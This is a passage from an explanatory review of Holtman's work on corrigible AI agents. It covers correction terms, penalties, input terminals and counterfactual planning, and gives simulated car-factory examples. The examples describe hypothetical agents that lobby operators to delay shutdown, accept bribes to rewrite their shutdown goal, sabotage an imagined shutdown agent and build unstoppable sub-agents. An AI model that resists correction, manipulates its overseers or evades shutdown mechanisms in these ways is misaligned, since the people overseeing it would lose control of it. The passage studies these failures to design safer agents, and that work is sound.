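Holtman acknowledges this. He thinks some version of C1 is probably unavoidable, and says whether it holds will depend on how robustly people build the agent and on the society around it. To argue that his agent meets the fourth desideratum for successors, he relies on the incentive to protect R, which he supports with a separate proof and the earlier work on self-modification.

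The separate proof compares two actions before the button is pressed. One changes R_S in a way that would lead to different behaviour, and the other leaves R_S alone. As in the factory example, f_c is the same either way, so the action that changes R_S always scores lower. The proof therefore derives the agent's refusal to make the change, which C1 only assumes.

However, the proof assumes some chance that the shutdown button will be pressed. It also assumes that the altered successor satisfies its own versions of the three constraints, meaning that it keeps its new function and follows the new shutdown goal after a press. Most importantly, it assumes that the two actions are identical in every other respect. The proof therefore shows that the agent won't change its shutdown goal when it gains nothing else by doing so, but not that it will refuse if the change saves time or memory, or if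 somebody offers to pay for it.

The theorem about realistic agents has the same gap. Everitt and colleagues assume that the world's response to an action doesn't depend on how the agent modifies itself, which excludes cases where the agent is paid to modify itself. They also consider only changes the agent makes to itself. Their result covers only the situations the agent actually reaches, whereas C1 covers every possible state.

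C1 is also limited to the reward function. Holtman places the agent's planning procedure and discount rate outside the modeled world, so nothing can alter them. He expects that a designer could move more of the agent into that world and use the same kind of proof. Until someone does, the results don't cover an agent that keeps its reward function but rewrites the code that uses it to choose actions.

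### The Weasel and the Cat

C1 can fail because no available action protects the reward function, or because an action that changes it is worth more. Holtman illustrates these cases with two imaginary animals.

In his example, an Unstoppable Weasel gets into the agent's computer and chews the wiring until the reward function is scrambled. The agent can do nothing to stop it, so no design is corrigible in a world with such a Weasel, and a proof of corrigibility can't fairly be expected to cover this case.

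The Bribal Cat is a more serious test. Just before step 3, it offers the factory agent extra petrol cars if the agent replaces f_c with zero. In the simulation, the agent refuses 4 cars but accepts 6, which is less than the factory makes in one step. Its successor then lobbies to delay the button press.

The agent loses only the few cars that its successor will give up in order to lobby, because it scores the successor by the original function, under which a delay neither helps nor harms. That score doesn't include the button owners' loss of control. In the earlier example, the agent would lose about 85 cars by altering the shutdown goal, so f_c protects the shutdown goal much better than it protects itself.

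The agent can also misbehave before it accepts the bribe. When each lobbying action can move the button press by one and a half steps, the agent spends its first two steps lobbying for an *earlier* press and then accepts. The press comes immediately after it accepts, so its successor has no time to waste cars on lobbying. Holtman finds it very encouraging that an agent expecting to lose its reward function tries to limit the damage as measured by that function, though here the agent does so by manipulating the people with the button.

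Holtman also tried a stronger defence, a penalty of 10,000 whenever the reward function changes. The agent then refuses a bribe of 5,004 cars and accepts one of 5,006. Each petrol car is worth 2, so the penalty raises the bribe needed by 5,000 cars. A large enough penalty will defeat any bribe of known size, but Holtman points out two problems with making it too large. The agent may devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from very unlikely events, such as giant meteorites, and it becomes easy to blackmail. If somebody threatens to change its reward function unless it hands over two cars, worth 4, the agent should comply as long as it puts the chance that they will carry out the threat above 1 in 2,500.

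The Cat is a humorous example of a weakness that would also arise in ordinary situations. The agent would have the same kind of incentive to remove its correction term if a program without the term ran faster, or if a customer preferred a machine without it.

### Virtual self-sabotage

Holtman found another failure while working on the proofs. He could not complete them without C3, so he asked whether the agent might gain by making C3 false. The agent can gain this way by building a machine that reads its reward function and stops electric car production if that function is R_S.

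The machine never switches on in the real factory, because the real agent always holds R. But to calculate f_c, the agent works out what an imaginary agent holding R_S would earn, and in that calculation the machine does switch on. If the machine stops production completely, the imaginary agent earns 0 instead of 86.5, so f_c rises from 86.5 to 173. The real agent still makes its electric cars after the press, so sabotaging the imaginary agent raises the real agent's total from 173 to 259.5.

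The agent now prefers a press to no press, and an early press to a late one. In the simulations, it builds the machine and lobbies for an earlier press at all five levels of lobbying power that Holtman reports. This brings back the incentive that f_c was designed to remove, although the agent has kept its reward function intact.

One solution is to make the machine impossible to build. Agents holding R and R_S act identically after a button press, so a machine could distinguish them only by looking inside the computer. Designers could shield the computer, surround it with noise generators, and penalise the agent for letting anything come close. Holtman finds this unsatisfactory because an agent with a flawed understanding of physics may believe in a machine that could never work, and that belief is enough to inflate the correction.

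Holtman's better solution uses a revised term, f_cT, in which the imaginary agents still have R stored in their computers but act as if they held R′_N or R_S. A detector that reads the computer finds R every time, so it can't single out the imaginary shutdown agent. The auditors in the earlier example would find nothing wrong either. He no longer needs C2 or C3 for his proofs, only a version of C1.

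However, the revised term seems to weaken the protection of the shutdown goal. Holtman proves the incentive to protect R_S only for f_c, and his proof doesn't carry over to f_cT as he defines it. His definition starts from whatever function the agent holds, and substitutes the normal or shutdown goal only if that function is exactly R. If the agent has altered its shutdown goal, it no longer holds R, so the definition makes no substitution and both terms of f_cT describe what the altered agent will do.

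A factory agent that has rewritten its shutdown goal makes petrol cars after the button is pressed, and those cars score −173 under the original function. The first term of f_cT is their value under the normal goal, 173, and the second is their value under the original shutdown goal, −173. The correction is therefore 173 − (−173) = 346, which brings the total to 173, the same as for an agent that kept its shutdown goal. This correction makes C unstable, and it applies in full to a successor that carries on as if nobody had pressed the button. The tie-breaking rule still favours leaving the function alone, but any side benefit of changing it would outweigh that rule.

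Calculating f_cT as if the agent held R, whatever it really holds, appears to be a simple repair. The correction for the altered agent would then be 86.5 again, and its total −86.5. Holtman acknowledges that the behaviour of an agent with f_cT is not well understood in a world that can force it to lose its reward function.

### The part of the 2015 defect that f_c answers

Unlike the 2015 agent, an agent with f_c will give up something to keep the shutdown goal in its own code. How much it will give up depends on how likely the shutdown button is to be pressed and how much harm the altered goal would do.

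This protection covers the agent's reward function but not the rest of the world, so the agent can keep the function and still disconnect the button it refers to. Sub-agents and machinery also belong to x, the part of the state outside the reward function, and f_c subtracts only what a true shutdown-maximiser could earn from x. If the agent builds a crane that nobody can stop, a true shutdown-maximiser couldn't stop it either, so the amount subtracted falls along with the amount earned.

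## Whether sub-agents and equipment can still be shut down

f_c cancels the loss from building a crane that nobody can stop, so one of the two 2015 defects remains for everything outside the agent's own reward function. As in Theorem 6, the agent will accept any harm after a button press in exchange for even the smallest gain before it.

### Two simulations in the car factory

Holtman shows this with equipment that will break down. At step 10, a physical process will destroy the agent's ability to build electric cars. The agent can prevent this at step 3 by building one fewer petrol car, which lowers its reward by 2. After the button press at the end of step 6, electric cars are the only product with a positive reward.

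The agent without a correction gives up the car and saves the equipment, but it also lobbies for a later press of the stop button. The agent with f_c does not give up the car. It builds petrol cars for six steps and electric cars for three, then is idle for the remaining sixteen.

In a second simulation, the agent can interrupt production to build another assembly line, run by a sub-agent, that makes only petrol cars. One version of the sub-agent stops when the main agent signals it to. The other cannot process signals and keeps building petrol cars regardless. Both take the same resources to build. The agent without a correction builds only the version that stops, because it takes into account what the line will do after the button press. The agent with the correction f_c is indifferent between the two versions.

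The cancellation is visible in the amounts, worked out here from the factory's rewards and its discount of 10% per step:

| Before the press, the agent | Earned under R_S | f_c | Total after the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the equipment | 86.5 | 86.5 | 173 |
| Lets the equipment fail | 27.1 | 145.9 | 173 |
| Builds a second line that stops | 66.5 | 279.5 | 346 |
| Builds a second line that doesn't stop | −86.5 | 432.5 | 346 |

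The agent is indifferent between building a sub-agent with a stop function and building one without it only because both take the same resources. If leaving out the stop function saved enough resources to make one more car, the agent would leave it out.

### The penalty g_c and a sixth desideratum

Holtman responds by adding a penalty to the normal goal:

g_c = −10,000 if V(R_S, R_S x) < τ, and 0 otherwise

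At each step, the agent works out how much reward an agent with the shutdown goal could earn if it took over in the current state of the world. If that amount is below a minimum, τ, the agent loses 10,000. In the simulations, τ is 5, half of what ten electric cars earn in one step.

The penalty serves a requirement that is not on the 2015 list. Holtman's sixth desideratum asks that the agent have an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators it will need for shutdown to be at least minimally successful. (An actuator is anything through which the agent acts on the world, such as an assembly line.)

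With g_c added, the agent gives up one car at step 3 to save its electric production. It also builds only the sub-agent that stops, because a shutdown agent that inherited the unstoppable line would lose 20 per step on petrol cars and earn 10 on electric ones. The shutdown agent's prospects would therefore be below τ as soon as the line was running.

The equipment case is less direct, because the equipment still works when people press the button. At that point a shutdown agent could earn 27.1, well above τ, so the penalty never applies before the press. Instead, it enters through the first term of f_c, which is what an agent with R′_N would earn if it continued from x. R′_N includes g_c, and in that hypothetical future the equipment fails at step 10, so the penalty applies at every step from then on. Discounted to step 3, this lowers the agent's score by about 39,000, compared with 2 for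 the car.

Because the penalty continues in this imagined future, the agent can't escape it by getting someone to press the button. The penalty is the same whenever the button is pressed, so g_c gives the agent no reason to lobby for an earlier or later press.

The agent will give up a great deal to keep what a shutdown agent could earn above τ, but nothing to raise it further. If the physical process only cut electric production from ten cars per step to six, a shutdown agent could earn 62.7 after the press instead of 86.5. Since 62.7 is still above τ, the agent would again not give up one car to prevent the loss.

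The designers also have to choose τ to suit the shutdown goal. In the construction example, the shutdown goal gives 0 if the machinery halts and −1,000,000 if it doesn't. With τ at 5, the agent would incur the penalty whichever software it wrote, so it would write the unsafe version to save 0.01. With τ at −1, only the unsafe software would incur the penalty, so the agent would include the safe halt. In this example, g_c therefore removes the 2015 defect if τ is chosen suitably.

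### Paying only nine tenths of the correction

Holtman also tried weakening the correction to 0.9 f_c. Writing V_N and V_S for the two terms of f_c, the agent's expected reward after a press becomes

V_S + 0.9 × (V_N − V_S) = 0.9 V_N + 0.1 V_S

The shutdown terms no longer cancel completely, so a tenth of the shutdown goal affects what the agent does before the press. In the sub-agent example, the line that doesn't stop lowers V_S by 153, so the agent loses 15.3 by building it. In the simulation it builds the one that stops. (Holtman's text describes this agent as lacking g_c and his table of results lists it as having g_c, but the algebra favours the stoppable line either way.)

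Whether the agent saves the electric equipment depends on the size of the fraction. By the same arithmetic, an agent with 0.9 f_c would also save it, because at step 3 a tenth of the later loss is 3.9, which is more than the 2 it gives up. An agent with 0.95 f_c would let the equipment fail, because a twentieth of the loss is 1.95, which is less than 2.

The disadvantage is that the agent no longer gets full compensation for a press. It loses a tenth of the difference between V_N and V_S, so it has an incentive to delay the press. Holtman calls this incentive weak, and in his simulation the agent lobbies twice and delays the press by two steps. Each step of delay gains it about 3.2, while each lobbying action loses it 2 because it builds one fewer petrol car. Without the second assembly line, a step of delay would gain it only 1, so it would not lobby at the same lobbying power.

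The incentive therefore grows with the value of what the agent would lose if the button were pressed, and an agent running an entire industry might have a strong incentive. Armstrong and O'Rourke's (1 − ε) repair has a similar weakness, although it reduces only the amount subtracted for the new goal and still fully compensates the agent for losing the old one.

### A sub-agent that builds only engines

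Neither remedy works if the harm doesn't affect the value of the shutdown goal. In Holtman's example, the agent builds a sub-agent to run a line that makes engines for petrol cars. The shutdown goal subtracts 2 for every new petrol car but nothing for an engine, so V_S stays the same even if the line never stops making engines. The penalty g_c doesn't apply, and a tenth of the loss is zero.

The fault is in R_S rather than f_c, because even the agent without a correction has no reason to make this engine line stoppable. The designers could add engines to R_S, but the agent might instead build a sub-agent that makes pistons or drills for oil. Soares and colleagues assumed a good shutdown goal while admitting that this was unrealistic, and the engine line is a small example of why.

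Holtman considers several ways to deal with such sub-agents. One is to penalise the agent for any existing sub-agent that it created and nobody can stop. The designers would need to define "created by the agent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible. He illustrates the difficulty with a hobby club that the agent founded and subsidises, where people build petrol engines for fun. After the stop button is pressed, the agent would probably end the subsidy, but it is unclear whether it may disband the club, or whether it must stop the members if they start another with their own money.

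He suggests borrowing from property rights and giving the agent clear boundaries. Stopping could then mean minimising simple physical quantities, such as motion, in the parts of the world the agent owns. Another possibility is to rely on prices. If buying components is the easiest way to make a sub-agent, and society ensures that components with a stop function are always cheaper, the agent will buy those.

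### Whether desideratum 4 is proved or assumed

Holtman ultimately relies on none of these measures. He argues that an advanced agent will usually prefer sub-agents it can control, even if the controls take extra resources. The agent works in an unpredictable world and doesn't know exactly which sub-goals it will pursue later, so a sub-agent it can stop and redirect is more useful to it. He calls this an "emergent incentive", meaning that it follows from the agent's goal without anyone building it in. He assumes for the rest of the paper that this incentive will be enough to satisfy the fourth desideratum.

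However, when he later reviews the desiderata one by one, he says that the same discussion "shows" that all likely agents of this kind will have the incentive. The discussion gives a plausible argument but no theorem or simulation to support it. The simulation could not have tested this argument, because the simulated agent predicts everything perfectly and so never needs to keep its options open.

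The argument is reasonable up to a point. Factory managers like their machines to have an off switch for much the same reason. But the argument has at least three weaknesses as support for desideratum 4.

Most importantly, f_c removes one of the best reasons for wanting stoppable sub-agents. An agent that expected to be corrected would value sub-agents that it could redirect afterwards. The agent with f_c plans as if its goal will never change, so it values flexibility only for pursuing the normal goal. The 2015 agent would have valued flexibility for that purpose just as much. If the emergent incentive is enough to satisfy desideratum 4 here, it would have gone a long way towards satisfying it in 2015.

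The incentive is also limited. The agent will include a stop function when the flexibility it provides is worth more than the resources it uses. For a simple sub-agent with one permanent job, such as making engines, that flexibility may be worth very little.

An agent that can stop its sub-agents may not do so. After someone presses the shutdown button, the agent acts only on R_S. R_S does not depend on engines, so the agent has no reason to signal the engine line to stop. The line would keep running despite having a working off switch, unless people could operate the switch themselves.

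How well desideratum 4 is supported therefore depends on what the agent builds. For successor agents, Holtman has a proof under the restrictive conditions described earlier. For sub-agents whose work the shutdown goal penalises, he has a formula and a simulation in which g_c gives the right result. For all other sub-agents, he assumes that the agent will meet the requirement. In the discussion under his announcement, Holtman wrote that his approach still had "some hairy problems" with sub-agents, though he found them more tractable than the alternative of making every successor equally short-sighted.

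### The objection to penalties

In 2015, Soares and colleagues rejected several penalties, including one for building new agents without shutdown buttons, which is similar to g_c. They objected that an agent would respond to a penalty by looking for actions that fall outside the penalty's definition.

Such an action is easy to find for g_c, because the penalty depends on the shutdown agent's total reward. An unstoppable petrol line would lower that reward by 20 per step. If the agent also had the equipment to build 30 electric cars per step, the shutdown agent would still earn 10 per step, and g_c would not apply. The agent could then keep its unstoppable line. Whether it would do so depends on whether the extra electric capacity or the stop function requires fewer resources.

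As with Holtman's safety zone, the objection is weaker here than against a penalty for deception, because the agent gains little by making its sub-agents unstoppable. It saves only the resources it would have used to build the stop function.

Holtman (2020) uses the objection himself in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*. If people can upload new reward functions to an agent, the agent could gain unlimited reward by manipulating them into uploading a generous function. He expects an agent with that much at stake to find the loopholes in any penalty, so in that paper he uses a correction term instead of a penalty.

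His broader defence comes from the engineering of physical systems such as chemical plants, where designers combine several safety layers that fail for different reasons. No layer has to be perfect, because each reduces the risk left by the others. By this standard, designers who find a loophole in g_c should add another layer rather than abandon the design.

That defence depends on the layers failing independently, but g_c and 0.9 f_c both measure harm by R_S, so the engine line gets past both for the same reason. The emergent incentive and the pricing of components don't depend on R_S, so they are better candidates for a separate layer, but nobody had tested either. In the 2020 paper, Holtman lists sub-agents without a stop button among the remaining concerns, along with agents that dismantle equipment their current goal doesn't need. He says that robust layers exist for some of these concerns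 and that others are "still much more intractable".

### How much effort shutdown deserves

With g_c, the agent pursues R′_N before a button press instead of the R_N that the fifth desideratum requires. Holtman treats this as a permitted exception that makes the agent behave "slightly different", and in his equipment simulation the difference is one car.

The penalty could be much larger elsewhere. A penalty of 10,000 for a single step equals the value of 5,000 petrol cars, or 500 steps of the factory's normal production. The agent would give up a car to remove a 1 in 4,000 chance of incurring it. A large g_c pushes the agent towards the wasteful rechecking that Soares and colleagues had warned about. Holtman warned that the penalty for losing the reward function invites blackmail and excessive precautions, and the same warnings would apply to g_c.

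How much effort an agent should put into staying stoppable is an open question. Holtman's answer is that it should do nearly anything to keep a shutdown agent's prospects above τ, and nothing more. This answer is definite, but it depends on two numbers that the designers must choose, and neither the proofs nor the simulations show what they should be.

### What the agent loses by ignoring the press

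The simulated agent can predict exactly when people will press the button, but f_c makes this prediction irrelevant to its investments. Holtman lets the agent interrupt petrol production at a chosen step to improve the factory so it can build 20 petrol cars per step instead of 10. The agent makes this investment at step 3, 4, 5 or 6. At step 6 it gives up ten cars to build machinery it will never use, because the button is pressed before the next step. It still invests because f_c rewards it as if the machinery would run until the factory closes.

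The agent also turns down useful investments. At step 3 it can instead increase its electric production from 10 cars per step to some higher number. It does this if the new number is 25 or more, but not if it is 15 or 20, because up to 20 an agent with the normal goal would be no better off than with ten petrol cars. But the factory will make only electric cars from step 7 on, so building 15 per step instead of 10 would add about 28 to the agent's reward, valued at step 3, while interrupting production would lose it 20.

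The same problem affects the second assembly line. The sub-agent takes one step to respond to a stop signal, so the agent without a correction sends the signal just before the press. The agent with f_c waits until after the press, even if it also has g_c. As a result, the line makes ten more petrol cars that nobody wants.

Holtman accepts these losses in exchange for corrigibility. An agent that prepared for the button press would run the factory more efficiently but would also have a reason to influence when the press came. In a factory, the loss is some wasted production. But an agent in charge of a building site might start demolishing a wall an hour before a shutdown it fully expects, and g_c would stop it only if a half-demolished wall brought a shutdown agent's prospects below τ.

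## Accepting goal updates and planning in a counterfactual world

The stop button in the car factory works only once, and the agent has a reason to resist any later correction to its shutdown goal. In his 2020 paper, Holtman replaced the button with an input terminal that lets authorised people upload a new reward function at any time. They can use it to close a loophole, give the agent a different task or make it switch itself off.

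The following year he dropped the correction term. His later agents plan in an altered model of the world, where the button or terminal has no effect on them, and then act in the real world. He claims that this produces the same behaviour as the correction term and is much easier to understand.

### Updating the goal more than once

The 2020 agent has a fixed outer reward function, which Holtman calls the container, and a replaceable inner one, the payload. At each time step, the container uses the payload function that people uploaded most recently to score what happened in that step.

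He writes a state of the world as ipx. The signal i is the payload function in force now, p is the one that was in force a step earlier, and x is everything else, including the physical terminal and the people who use it. When the world changes from x to x′, the agent's reward is

i(x, x′) if i = p

i(x, x′) + V_p(ipx) − V_i(ipx) if i ≠ p

Here V_p(ipx) is the total discounted reward, scored by p, that an agent could earn from this state if it pursued p forever. V_i(ipx) is the same quantity for i. The agent receives a correction only when the payload function has just changed. The correction works like f_c, but it compares the functions before and after each upload, so it can handle any number of uploads, including uploads of functions that nobody had thought of when the agent started running.

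In the car factory example, where people now upload a new function instead of pressing a button, the corrected agent again doesn't lobby, however much lobbying power it has. The safety layer keeps people in control of the agent, but it doesn't protect them from bad decisions. If they later change their minds and upload the petrol function again, the agent doesn't interfere, even though in Holtman's story this makes runaway global warming more likely.

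### What the 2020 paper proves

The main theorem is that, at every step, the agent picks exactly the action it would pick if it had the current payload function and could never receive another. The theorem requires the terminal to correctly report the previous function, p.

The proof works backwards from the end of the agent's life. Suppose that from the next step onwards, the agent's total expected reward, including corrections, equals what it would earn by pursuing the function in force one step earlier, which is the present i, whatever people upload in between. The agent therefore chooses its present action to maximise i(x, x′) plus the discounted future value under i, as would an agent that will always have i. Any correction due in the present step is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice.

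Adding that correction to the total gives V_i + V_p − V_i = V_p, the value under the function in force one step before the present. The argument assumed the same about the next step, so the same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the start. For an agent that runs forever, Holtman takes the limit, which exists if the rewards are bounded and the agent discounts them.

He calls the resulting behaviour "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to that of a government agency that hands out subsidies for solar panels. The civil servants may know that the scheme is failing and that the rules will change next month, but they keep approving applications under the present rules until then and let somebody else decide the policy. Similarly, a project team that leaves its own cancellation out of its planning won't spend any of its budget lobbying managers to keep the project alive, so the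 decision stays with the managers.

A further theorem is that the agent behaves identically in two worlds that differ only in what determines the future signals. In one world, the owners control the terminal and upload functions after careful thought. In the other, a random number generator uploads them. The theorem needs an isolation condition, which is that the signal inside the agent's computer may affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. This condition excludes detectors that read the agent's reward function, which had caused trouble for f_c.

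Holtman limits this indifference to the digital signal in the computer. The terminal's circuit boards and the people who decide what to upload both belong to x. The agent may therefore still have an incentive to use the boards as spare parts, and it may not be indifferent to what the people do.

Both theorems are shorter than those of 2019 because the newer work doesn't treat the preservation of the reward function mathematically, as Holtman notes in the revision of his earlier paper. The container function lies outside the modelled world, so nothing can alter it.

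### Lobbying for other reasons

Holtman built a second version of the car factory to show that the agent can still have a reason to influence its operators. In this version, if people upload the electric function and see the factory still making petrol cars, they try the terminal again. When that fails too, they conclude that the system has a fault. After three steps of unwanted production, they attack the factory and permanently disable the petrol-car equipment, leaving the electric equipment intact. The agent can lobby to delay the attack as well as the upload.

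The attack happens only in the calculation of the correction. V_p describes an imaginary future in which the agent keeps its old goal for ever, so the people in it find that their terminal doesn't work and attack. The real agent switches to electric cars as soon as people upload the new function, so there is no attack in reality.

Before the upload, the real agent acts as the imaginary one would. The upload doesn't change the imaginary agent's goal, but it does start the countdown to the attack, after which the agent can build only electric cars, worth 10 per step instead of 20. The imaginary agent therefore has a reason to delay the upload, and so does the real one. In the simulations, whether it does so depends on its lobbying power:

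| Lobbying power | Corrected agent before the upload |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | Doesn't lobby |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Lobbies to delay the upload |
| 1 to 5 | Doesn't lobby |

At low power, the agent doesn't lobby because a delay would take more lobbying than it is worth. It is more surprising that the agent doesn't lobby at high power either, and Holtman finds it encouraging that the safety layer seems to work better as the agent becomes more powerful.

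The imaginary futures suggest a less comforting explanation, which is that the powerful agent leaves people alone because it calculates that it could manipulate them later if it had to. At a power of 1 or more, each lobbying action delays the attack by at least a full step, so the imaginary agent can wait until after the upload to lobby and still hold off the attack for the rest of the factory's life. It doesn't need to delay the upload as well. At a power below 1, it can hold off the attack only for a limited time, so it gains by starting earlier. If the attack came too soon after the upload for any lobbying in between, a powerful agent would also have a reason to delay the upload.

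Armstrong had criticized his own blocked-button design because people who find that the button doesn't work will probably resist. The simulation shows that this problem remains when the blocked button exists only in a calculation.

Holtman describes this agent as provably satisfying all five of the 2015 desiderata and his own sixth. That is true only of his formal versions. The payload function does not refer to the terminal, the agent is indifferent to the signal, and it pursues its current goal exactly as the equivalence theorem requires. But the second desideratum requires the agent to have no incentive to prevent the button press, and an agent that spends resources on postponing the press has something very close to such an incentive. The correction term could never remove this incentive, which comes from the normal goal and from how people react.

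Holtman doubts that anyone can remove this residual incentive in every real case. He accepts it because a penalty for manipulating people, the obvious alternative, would need a sensor that reliably detects manipulation, and nobody knows how to build one.

### From a proof to a real machine

An agent in the real world has to learn how the world works. Holtman therefore designed a version that builds a predictive model from its experience and plans a limited number of steps ahead. He gave the model a fixed form in which the terminal's record is always correct and the signal never affects anything else. Versions of both theorems, limited to the planning horizon, then hold inside the model however little the agent has learned.

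An agent can be indifferent to the terminal's signal from the moment it starts, because this indifference comes from how the agent calculates and doesn't depend on knowing what its movements do. Most safety properties can't hold that early. For example, a new agent can't guarantee that it will never break a vase, because it doesn't yet know which of its movements break vases.

The agent's effect on the world depends on whether its predictions are right, so theorems about its calculations can all be true even when it causes a disaster. Holtman gives the example of an agent that considers painting pink polka dots on a robot and driving it into the building that houses the agent's computer. The robot would tamper with the computer's inputs to report more cars. Sensors around the computer would detect this, and the reward function includes a large penalty for it. But the agent has never seen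 a robot with polka dots enter the building, and its model wrongly predicts only a 0.027% chance of detection in each step. The agent sends the robot, which corrupts the safety software, and the factory later explodes.

He compares the problem to building a bridge. An engineer calculates the forces on each steel beam in a computer model and requires the steel to be, say, three times as strong as the model demands. The factor of three covers weak steel, extreme weather and errors in the model, but nobody can derive it from the model. Engineers settle on such numbers through what he calls a safety culture, a set of written and unwritten rules for deciding when science gives no definite answer. Unlike the bridge calculation, the proofs about the terminal hold for any environment the mathematics can describe. But they assume the agent's computer always works as specified, and a real computer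 can lose power or suffer damage. His design therefore leaves five metres of mostly empty space around the computer, and he treats the choice of five metres as the same kind of decision as the factor of three.

### Planning in one world and acting in another

The 2020 paper mentions in passing that the learning agent doesn't need to predict uploads, because it behaves the same way if it assumes that the present payload function will stay in place. Holtman gave no proof but promised to return to the idea. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) made it the basis of a general design method.

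The method uses diagrams in which an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second. Holtman introduces them with a game in which a player throws a green die and a red die and adds the two numbers. The diagram has a node for each die, a node for the score, and an arrow from each die to the score. A rule written above each node determines its value. To define a counterfactual game, Holtman copies the diagram and changes the rule for the red die so that it always shows 6. In the altered game, the score is at least 7, and anyone can calculate the exact probability of every score.

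For an agent, he draws two such diagrams. The learning world contains the agent and its real surroundings. The planning world exists only inside the agent's computer, and its diagram marks the agent's actions with squares and its rewards with diamonds. At each time step, the agent goes through the same procedure:

1. It adds what it has just observed and done to a record.
2. A learning system turns the record into a prediction function, L, which gives the probability of each next state after each action.
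3. The agent constructs a planning world that starts from the present state and changes as L predicts.
4. It works out which policy earns the most expected reward there.
5. It performs the action that this policy recommends, in the real world.

An agent is an ordinary planner if its planning world is its best forecast of reality, and a counterfactual planner if the designers deliberately make the planning world different. For instance, they can end the planning world after a fixed number of steps, and the agent will then never spend resources on anything that takes longer to produce a reward. The designers alter only the diagram, so L remains as accurate as the learning system can make it.

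### The stop-button agent

To build an agent with a stop button, Holtman adds a mode to the learning world. The mode starts as "go" and changes permanently to "stop" when someone presses the button. In "go" mode, the agent performs the action chosen in the planning world. In "stop" mode, it does nothing or follows a shutdown procedure that the designers prepared.

He leaves the mode out of the planning world. People there can still press the button, and the agent may correctly predict that they will, but the press doesn't stop the agent from carrying out the rest of its plan. The agent therefore has no direct reason to spend resources on preventing a press. The real agent still stops when the button is pressed, because its mode overrides the plan.

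This design also avoids managing the news. In the planning world, a coin landing tails is worth 0 whether or not an arm then presses the button, so the agent gains nothing by building the arm. Soares and colleagues had hoped counterfactual reasoning would achieve this, but they imagined holding the button's state fixed, whereas Holtman lets it change and removes its effect on the agent.

Other conditions can switch the mode to "stop". One is a time limit, in case the people in charge become unable to press the button. Another protects against a sudden increase in the agent's power by stopping the agent if, before it acts, it calculates that the expected reward of its best plan exceeds a limit set by the designers. An agent that had found a way to become much more capable would expect much more reward than usual, so this interlock could stop it before it took the first step. Since the planning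 world contains no interlocks, the agent has no direct reason to disable them.

### The input-terminal agent

Holtman first builds an unsafe agent to show what goes wrong. The agent plans using a forecast of the real world, in which each step's reward depends on the function the terminal will be sending at that time. Suppose the current function counts paperclips, and the agent can either make 10 paperclips or take over the terminal and upload a function that returns 10^10000 at every step. Taking over the terminal earns nothing in the present step but an enormous amount in the next, so the agent would try it even with a 1% chance of winning a fight for the terminal.

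To make the agent safe, he redraws the arrows so that the reward at every future step comes from the function the terminal is sending *at present*. Uploading the generous function earns 0 paperclips in the present step and no longer brings any advantage later, while making paperclips earns 10, so the agent makes paperclips. People in the planning world can still use the terminal, but this no longer affects the agent's rewards or actions.

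In the real world, the agent rereads the terminal at every step and builds a new planning world around whatever function it finds. If people upload a function that rewards staples, the agent starts making staples in the next step, although it had never planned for the change.

The diagram shows the agent's indifference. If no chain of arrows leads from an action, through the future signal, to a reward, the agent can't gain by controlling the signal. Holtman considers the diagram an improvement on the "dense mathematical proofs" of his 2020 paper.

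### The same choice by two routes

A small invented example shows how the correction term and the planning world lead to the same action. The car factory has two steps left, and rewards are not discounted. People will press the button against petrol cars after the first step unless the agent lobbies them. If the agent builds ten petrol cars in the first step, it earns 20 and people press the button. If it builds nine and lobbies, it earns 18 and nobody presses the button. In the second step, the agent can earn at most 10 if the button was pressed, by building ten electric cars, or 20 if it wasn't, by building ten petrol cars.

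| First action | No correction | Correction term | Planning world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build ten petrol cars | 20 + 10 = 30 | 20 + 10 + 10 = 40 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| Build nine and lobby | 18 + 20 = 38 | 18 + 20 = 38 | 18 + 20 = 38 |

The agent lobbies unless it has a correction term, which adds 20 − 10 = 10 after a press and makes honest production the better choice. The planning agent reaches the same totals without a correction term because it scores both steps by its present goal, as if the button did nothing.

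After the button press, the two agents still agree, and both build electric cars. The correction adds 10 to every option, so the corrected agent compares 10 + 10 = 20 for electric cars with −20 + 10 = −10 for petrol cars. The planning agent now has the new goal and compares 10 with −20.

They also share the 2020 agent's weakness. Suppose the factory has three steps left, and lobbying in the first step delays the press until after the second. Suppose also that people disable the petrol equipment if they see one step of petrol production after a press. In the planning world, honest production earns 20 + 20 + 10 = 50, because the factory can make only electric cars in the last step once the equipment is disabled. Lobbying earns 18 + 20 + 20 = 58, because the factory closes before people disable the equipment. The correction term gives the same totals, so both agents lobby.

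### How far the equivalence holds

Holtman states that his 2020 agent, which he built with indifference methods derived from Armstrong's, produces "exactly the same compute core behavior" as the input-terminal agent. He doesn't prove this separately, but most of a proof follows from the equivalence theorem, under which the corrected agent acts as if it will always have its current payload function. In the planning world, the agent does always have that function.

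The remaining steps require both agents to use the same predictions, discount rate and planning horizon, and to break ties in the same way. The terminal must report the previous function correctly, because the correction depends on it. The isolation condition must also hold, since the planning diagram has no arrow from the signal to the rest of the world.

Without isolation, the two designs are no longer equivalent, as the two-step example shows. Suppose a device reads the signal inside the agent's computer and locks the petrol line as soon as the new function arrives. The old goal is then worth only 10 in the second step after a press, so the correction falls to 10 − 10 = 0. Honest production scores 30 and lobbying 38, so the corrected agent lobbies. The planning agent cannot represent an effect of the signal on the petrol line. Unless it learns to predict the lock from something else, such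 as the sight of people typing at the terminal, it still scores honest production at 40 and doesn't lobby. In this case, its wrong model makes it behave better.

The equivalence also covers fewer of Armstrong's methods than readers might infer from the statement. It does cover his and O'Rourke's compensation for a change of reward function, which likewise credits the agent with what it could have earned under the old goal from the actual state of the world. Both agents therefore misjudge bets on their own later behaviour in the same way.

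Armstrong's own 2015 formula evaluates a press as if a chance event had blocked the signal, which leads its agent to accept bad gambles. The planning agent refuses these gambles because it predicts that the signal will almost certainly get through, even though its plan ignores the signal's effect on its own goal.

The stand-in events of 2017 differ even more from counterfactual planning, because they give the agent some reason to prepare for the shutdown goal, while the planning agent has no such reason. Counterfactual planning also differs from the policy counterfactual, which is based on what people would have done if the agent had followed a default policy, whereas the planning agent obeys what people actually do.

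### The counterfactual oracle

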